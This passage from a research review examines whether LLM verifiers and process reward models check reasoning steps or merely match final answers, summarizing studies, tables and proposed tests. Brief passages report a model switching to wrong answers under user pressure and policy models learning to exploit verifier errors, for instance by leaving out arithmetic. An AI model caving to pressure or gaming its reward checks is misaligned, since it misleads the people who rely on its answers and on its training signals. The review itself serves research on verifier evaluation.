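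However, accumulated false alarms don't seem to explain the lower average accuracy. Verifiers missed 42.2% of flawed chains, so a balanced accuracy of 0.614 means they accepted about 65% of sound chains, almost the same as the 65.5% they accepted when they read whole chains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted more sound chains than the 7.8% it had accepted when it read whole chains. The verifiers were probably more reluctant to flag any one step, which would have offset the extra chances for a false alarm. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the verifiers missed more flawed chains, and either the lost context or the lost conclusion could have caused that.

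An experimenter could separate the two by asking for one judgment per step in every version and varying only what else the verifier sees. One version would show the whole chain, another would mask only the answer, and a third would hide every step after the one being judged. In the second version, the verifier might still be able to work out the answer.

Other studies include parts of this design. The step verifier in *Right Is Not Enough* judges one step at a time and can see the later steps, as in the version of the design that shows the whole chain.

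Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a verifier grade each step of competition proofs, either with the full solution in view or with no surrounding steps. Both versions gave a worse balance of errors found and false alarms than their main method, which first rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks with explicit premises. But the version with no surrounding steps hides the earlier steps too, so it doesn't show the effect of hiding only the later ones.

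Barkallah and colleagues also ran their verifiers up to eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. False alarms accumulate over runs as they do over steps. With more runs, the verifiers found more of the real errors, but each flag tended to be less reliable.

### Removing the question

A verifier that can't see the question can't easily solve the problem itself, so it has to judge the reasoning mostly from the steps it is given. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) withheld the question from outcome and process reward models. They also swapped the question for a different one, replaced the original question's numbers with random ones, cut the first or last half of the solution's steps, and cut all the steps, leaving only the boxed answer.

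They measured how much each change moved a solution's score, as |r − r*|, where r is the original score and r* the new one. For a PRM, r is the score of the final step. In the main comparison, a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32 solutions to each question in four sets of math problems.

Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Substituting another question changed them more. Random numbers had the largest effect of any change to the question, especially on GSM8K. Cutting the last half of the steps often changed the scores more than cutting the first half. Leaving only the answer changed the scores most.

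That last result is evidence against pure answer matching, because a verifier that solved the problem and compared final answers would give a bare answer the same score as a full solution. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a bare answer looks unlike the solutions that reward models learn from, which alone may have changed the score.

Xu and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of several solutions after each change. The table shows the percentage of picks that had the correct answer, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork PRM picked from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The two Llama reward models picked from eight solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

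| What the reward model saw | Skywork PRM | Llama ORM | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

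Removing the question reduced the Skywork PRM's gain over using no reward model by only 0.4 points, but the full gain was only 2.1 points. For each of the three reward models, removing the question eliminated between a fifth and three tenths of this gain. So the question matters, though most of the gain remains without it.

The bottom half of the table comes close to an answer-masking test, because the reward models saw only the first half of each solution, which usually doesn't include the answer. A model that relied on comparing stated answers would pick almost at random and lose its gain. The Llama ORM kept three quarters of its gain and the Llama PRM three fifths, so both must have used information in the early steps, even if they only matched figures there with figures they had predicted. The Skywork PRM lost nearly all of its gain, but that gain was only two points, which is too small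 to support much of a conclusion.

Xu and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and don't truly understand how it relates to the question. When the question was replaced with one that didn't match the solution, both Llama models did slightly worse than no reward model, so they were clearly using the question when they had one.

A score should also change when the numbers in the question change. If the shop has 7 boxes instead of 12, the correct answer becomes "no", and both a step checker and an answer matcher should reject the old chain. If the shop has 15 boxes, 100 pens are left and the answer is still "yes". An answer matcher should then still accept "96, 76, yes", while a step checker should reject it because the question no longer mentions 12 boxes. Replacing numbers at random mixes these cases. Choosing numbers that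 preserve the answer would be a good way to test for answer matching without editing the chain.

A stable score also doesn't show that a reward model is checking the steps. The model might be responding to a fluent style or a familiar layout, which both remain when the question is removed. Xu and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish increases in score from decreases, and they don't compare sound solutions with flawed ones that have the same answer. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate a chain effect.

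Removing both the question and the answer would test more cleanly whether a verifier checks calculations. For the flawed pen chain, the verifier would be given only 12 × 8 = 98 and 98 − 20 = 78. With no problem to solve and no answer to match, it would have to check the product to have a sound basis for rejecting the chain. The test can't detect a misreading of the question, however. A chain that begins 12 × 9 = 108 would pass, because the verifier wouldn't have the question, which gives 8 pens per box.

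### Deriving a hidden answer

Some studies hide the answer and ask a model to work it out from the chain of reasoning. This measures whether the chain contains enough information to reach the answer. It doesn't test the model as a verifier, because the model never has to judge whether a step is valid.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, call this property sufficiency. They delete the answer wherever its exact text appears in the chain, then have GPT-4o mini predict the answer twice, once with the question and once without. If q is the question, t′ is the chain without its answer, and ŷ is the prediction, then

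Sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

The sound pen chain would probably fail, because a reader who sees only 96 − 20 = 76 cannot know that the question asks about 70 and would be unlikely to answer "yes". If the question asked for the number of pens left, the same chain would probably pass.

A flawed chain can also pass. Suppose the question asks for the number and the chain misreads the boxes as holding 9 pens, giving 12 × 9 = 108 and 108 − 20 = 88. A reader who trusts the chain answers 88 with or without the question, so the chain counts as sufficient. A more careful reader answers 88 without the question but, with it, notices the mistake and answers 76. Because the two answers differ, the chain counts as insufficient, and the more careful checking lowers the score.

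Yu and colleagues call their measure permissive, since a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. They consider a low score more informative, because it means the chain is too vague to show where the answer came from. After they trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. In some tasks, the model got more answers right while its chains shrank to high-level plans. A verifier has little to check in such a chain and may have to re-solve the problem to judge it.

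*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) hides the question and the end of the reasoning chain, and asks the reader to predict the answer. In one worked example from its prompt, a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and the chain breaks off at 36 / 2. The reader should fill in 18 and continue to the total, 54. The task requires filling gaps, but the same habit may lead a verifier to overlook a missing step.

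Researchers have to hide the answer in these tests because a model might otherwise just copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning mostly follows an explicit statement such as "the answer is X", even when the steps contain the correct result. Taşaltı and colleagues describe this tendency as strongest in small models. The work concerns models that give their own answer, so it doesn't directly show how a model grades someone else's.

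In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a judge reads a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question and reports which letter that reasoning leads to. The judge is told the possible letters but doesn't see the question or the correct answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B sometimes switched to a wrong answer under pressure from a user, and in 50.7% of the first switches its reasoning still led to the correct letter. These cases could supply natural examples of good reasoning followed by a wrong answer, but someone would first have to check that the reasoning was sound, because the judge doesn't.

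## Training and prompting verifiers to check steps

Developers try to make verifiers check steps by changing their training or instructions, and the same tests can show whether this has worked. If it has, the chain effect should rise and the answer effect on flawed steps should fall. The answer effect on sound steps needn't fall, because a verifier that checks steps should still reject "96, 76, no".

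Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements. Suppose that half of a benchmark's chains are sound with correct answers, 40% are flawed with wrong answers, and 10% are flawed with correct answers. The invented figures below show a verifier before training and three ways training might change it.

| | Before | Stricter | Better answer matcher | Better step checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
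| V(sound, correct) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| V(flawed, correct) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| V(flawed, wrong) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Chain effect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Answer effect, flawed steps | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The verifier that is better at matching answers gains the most accuracy, although its chain effect is unchanged. The stricter verifier catches more flawed chains of both kinds, but only because it rejects more chains, whether or not they are flawed.

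### What outcome labels can teach

The approach that needs the least labelling is to train a verifier on final answers and hope that it learns to check steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found surprising agreement between their outcome-trained reward models and human step labels, which gave some support to this hope. When they trained models to write solutions, rewarding only final answers gave about the same rate of wrong answers as supervising the steps, with less labelling. To get sound steps, however, they needed either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. With these, 3.4% of the solutions that reached correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

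Their problems came from GSM8K, where a mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so a model trained only to predict whether the answer is right may learn to look for mistakes. On harder problems, mistakes predict the outcome less well. If every ProcessBench solution with a wrong answer contains an error, a perfect step checker's verdicts would match the outcome label on 393 of the 400 GSM8K solutions (98%) but on only 741 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions (74%). The remaining solutions contain errors but reach correct answers.

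In a footnote, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of a PRM. Some researchers define it as a model that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, and others as a model that judges whether a step is correct. The first kind can rate an incorrect step such as "12 × 8 = 98" highly, as a Monte Carlo label does.

Lightman and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the supervision. When the models chose among 500 solutions, step labels from a large process reward model (PRM) worked best, followed by whole-solution labels from the same PRM, then labels based on final answers. A PRM can mark a solution wrong even when its answer is right, which probably explains part of its advantage over final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues caution that the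 MATH dataset may exaggerate this weakness of final-answer labels. They also measured success by the chosen solution's answer, so the experiment doesn't show the effect on the quality of the reasoning.

Some newer methods build in the assumption that a correct answer means sound reasoning. The model in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) predicts h_t, the probability that a chain first goes wrong at step t. For a chain with a correct answer, its training loss is

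Loss = −log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)]

The loss is smallest when every h is zero, so given "98, 78, yes", training pushes the model to treat the false product as correct.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to repair Monte Carlo labels. A language model checks whether each continuation that reached the right answer did so by explicitly correcting the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This should help when a model goes back and corrects its mistake, but not with the pen chain, where the continuations carry 98 forward and reach "yes" without correcting anything.

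### Training on paired chains

Chi and Wang train PRMs without outcome labels, using their 20,000 pairs of valid and corrupted logical chains. The PRM receives the steps so far and a candidate step, then scores the words "true" and "false". Training pushes it to score "true" higher for valid steps and "false" higher for the first corrupted step and every step after it. Like Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM never receives later steps.

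They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in this way and used the resulting PRMs to pick one of eight solutions to each problem in seven logic benchmarks. Each solution's score was the score of its lowest-scoring step. The comparison PRMs were versions of the same base models trained on other step-level data or adapted to mathematics.

| Average accuracy of the chosen answer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
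| Untrained base model as selector | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison PRM | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| PRM trained on paired chains | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common of the eight answers | 0.574 | 0.540 |
| Perfect selector | 0.860 | 0.800 |

The gains are 6.3 and 4.8 percentage points over the untrained models, but only 1.6 and 0.5 over the best comparison PRMs. The comparison with majority voting is unreliable for Llama. The seven published majority scores average 0.609, not 0.574, which would put majority voting ahead of the new PRM. On one benchmark, majority voting is reported to score 0.720 and a perfect selector 0.604. Majority voting cannot beat a perfect selector, so at least one published figure is wrong.

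Even a clear gain would be weak evidence of step checking, because this best-of-N test gives full credit for a flawed solution with the correct answer. Such solutions are probably common on these benchmarks, because several of them use questions about whether one statement follows from another, which have only a few possible answers.

The transfer to mathematics is better evidence, because ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step. The Llama PRM's average F1 score there rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Chi and Wang reasonably call this result preliminary. The PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, though it started from a different model and was trained on mathematics. Part of the Llama PRM's gain may come from learning how to score steps at all, since its initial score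 suggests that it could barely do the task before training.

Chi and Wang don't separate the flawed ProcessBench chains with correct answers from the rest. They also don't report how their PRMs perform on their own paired chains, where they test only general models such as GPT-5. Their results therefore don't show whether the training raised the chain effect.

### Overcrediting

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, try to correct PRMs' tendency to give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, which they call overcrediting. They trace it partly to training data that contains far more correct steps than incorrect ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct although only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a solution that fails usually begins with several correct steps.

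Their concern is that overcrediting limits what a system can gain from a verifier. Suppose that a share g of sampled solutions is good, and that the verifier accepts a share α of the bad solutions and rejects a share β of the good ones. If the system samples many solutions and picks one that the verifier accepts, the chance that it is good approaches

g(1 − β) / [g(1 − β) + (1 − g)α]

With g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0, the limit is 83%, however many solutions the system samples. When the verifier accepts some bad solutions, rejecting good ones lowers the limit as well as slowing the search. Raising β to 0.5 in this example lowers the limit to 71%. Agrawal and colleagues argue that rejecting good solutions merely slows the search, but this is true only when α is zero.

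#### The training objective

Standard training scores each step separately and pushes it towards 1 or 0. Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, compares a correct and an incorrect next step after the same earlier steps. If r⁺ and r⁻ are their scores, then

Loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))]

The loss falls as the gap between the scores widens, so training concentrates on ranking the correct step higher.

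PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. After the pen question, for example, "96 − 20 = 76" would be a wrong first step because no earlier step has established 96. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. PRISM then trains on easy pairs before hard ones. Pairs in which the model scores the wrong step higher make training unstable, so PRISM discards them, even though they include some of the errors the model judges worst.

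The objective suits systems that choose between steps better than it suits a verifier that must accept or reject a single step. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, and describe it as mostly a success because the correct step scores higher. With a cutoff of 0.5, a verifier would accept both steps, and its chain effect for that pair would be zero.

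#### The measured effect

Agrawal and colleagues applied PRISM to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On PRMBench, the model then accepted 47.1% of erroneous steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. When trained on the same enlarged data with the standard objective, the model still accepted 67.0% of erroneous steps, so the data alone doesn't explain the improvement. With the pairwise objective and only 12,000 pairs, it accepted 61.1%.

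The scores by type of error suggest that PRISM mostly taught the model about the order and necessity of steps. For redundant and circular steps, the average score rose from 52.1 to 59.7. For the group that includes false statements and contradictions, it was 71.0 both before training and after the last round, because the model caught more of these errors but also rejected more correct steps. This pattern fits the training data, in which most wrong steps are wrong only because they come too early.

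PRISM did less well on ProcessBench, where average F1 over the four collections fell from 73.0 to 72.3 after three rounds of training. The paper's abstract nonetheless claims an improvement in F1 on both benchmarks. On MATH, the share of errors the PRM located rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of sound chains it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. For the natural errors in ProcessBench, PRISM seems to have made the PRM stricter without making it better at telling sound chains from flawed ones. PRMBench may also favour PRISM a little, because the benchmark and the training pairs both come from PRM800K and may contain some of the same problems.

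A small Qwen model that learned from the PRM's scores had an accuracy of 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% without it. Results on five other benchmarks were mixed. Agrawal and colleagues don't report results for flawed chains with correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures how much the chain effect changed.

### Changing the instructions

A developer can also prompt a model to verify differently without training it. The prompt could tell the model not to solve the problem itself, but this instruction appears to be untested on its own. A test would run the verifier with and without the instruction on the same sound and flawed chains, all with correct answers. A verifier that shows no sign of re-solving the problem may still have done it, because a strong model may see the answer to an easy problem without writing out a solution.

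Instructing a verifier to check each step may not be enough. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues gave verifiers triangles of numbers in which each number is the sum of the two above it. In half of the triangles, a program had changed one digit in one sum. They prompted the verifier to examine each equation, and it seemed to do so in its written reasoning, but its verdicts were often wrong. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 on an F1 measure that combines accepting correct triangles and locating errors. It scored 98.1 when it received one addition at a time. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, so it failed on the full triangles because it did not apply that ability to every line.

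Verifiers didn't flag more of the flawed reasoning chains with correct answers when Yeadon and colleagues' physics prompt included a warning. But that prompt also gave them the certified answer, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

Another option is to ask for separate verdicts on the steps and the answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* uses separate judges in this way, but the evidence for them is their agreement with human labels, which is not a chain effect. If one model gives both verdicts in the same reply, they can influence each other, so it would be safer to collect the verdict on the steps before showing the answer.

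### Dividing the chain

Fang and colleagues also divided ProcessBench solutions into paragraphs. The verifier judged each paragraph using the ones it had already accepted, and stopped at the first error. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B located 64.4% of errors this way, up from 45.3% when it read the whole solution, while its acceptance of sound solutions fell only from 91.9% to 90.3%. Acceptance fell further for other models. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B located 57.0% of errors, up from 30.9%, but its acceptance of sound solutions fell from 90.0% to 64.6%.

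PARC, which first has a model extract the premises each step needs, worked less well than supplying all the earlier paragraphs, scoring 66.5 against 72.7 for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH. Fang and colleagues think the extraction is fragile, because a good step can look unsupported if the model leaves out a premise. Barkallah and colleagues had more success with stated premises, but they worked with proofs, which have no final answer to match.

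In the physics study, by contrast, judging one step at a time slightly lowered accuracy. Fang and colleagues mostly used older and weaker models, which may benefit more from shorter tasks, and the physics chains may depend more on context from later steps.

Their results combine flawed chains that reach correct answers with those that reach wrong ones. Only 94 of the roughly 594 flawed MATH solutions have correct answers, so the whole gain could have come from the other 500. *ParaStepVerifier*, which also judges steps separately, combines the two groups in its published scores too.

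*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents to check a solution. One follows it from the premises to the conclusion, the other works back from the conclusion, and both can run Python to check calculations. A single model then learns both roles, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the solution's label and −1 otherwise. The setup suggests that these labels come from comparing final answers. If so, the reward can discourage careful checking, because the verifier is penalized whenever it correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

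The trained model chose a correct answer 79.0% of the time when picking from 128 solutions to each MATH problem, compared with 70.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Better answer matching would also produce this gain.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) has a more suitable target, flawed solutions with correct answers. It compares how well three verifiers identify them: a PRM, a model prompted with a list of flaws, and a reward model that uses a grading rubric.

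### A fair test after training

A verifier trained on inserted errors will usually improve on similar errors, but it may have learned only the patterns produced by the program or model that inserted them. In Chi and Wang's data, for example, 36% of the errors involve misreading a rule that exactly one of two statements is true. A PRM could improve a lot by learning to handle that rule, without getting better at checking other inferences.

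Making the inserted errors realistic may not solve this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* compared inserted errors with 100 mistakes that a model had made in multiplication. A program generated 10,000 candidate errors at the point of each mistake, and the candidates included exact copies of nearly all the model's mistakes. The training still failed to carry over to natural mistakes, so closely matching the errors doesn't guarantee transfer, at least for self-correction.

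A fairer test would leave some types of error out of training, which Chi and Wang's data would allow. Researchers could train a PRM on the 15,701 chains in which a step draws a false or unsupported conclusion, then test it on the 4,299 with structural errors, such as circular reasoning or a missing prerequisite. Good results would show that it had learned something more general than the training templates. The test should also include sound chains that have been reworded, to control for traces of editing.

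The next test would use natural errors. ProcessBench already has 521 flawed and 1,179 sound chains that all reach correct answers. An experimenter could measure how often the verifier accepts each group before and after training. If the cutoff were set on separate data each time so that the verifier accepts, say, 90% of sound chains, a rise in the chain effect would be hard to attribute to greater strictness. Changing the stated answers of some flawed chains would show whether the answer effect had also fallen.

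Training a second verifier on the same chains, but with labels only for their final answers, would show how much of the improvement comes from the step labels. Without this comparison, extra practice with the subject or the format could also explain the gain.

Developers who plan to use the verifier as a reward also need to repeat the test as the model it rewards improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that a verifier's errors change during this kind of training and do the most harm when the model can find and reproduce them. It also reports that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A PRM that rejects false arithmetic might therefore look reliable at first and later reward a model that has learned to leave out the arithmetic.
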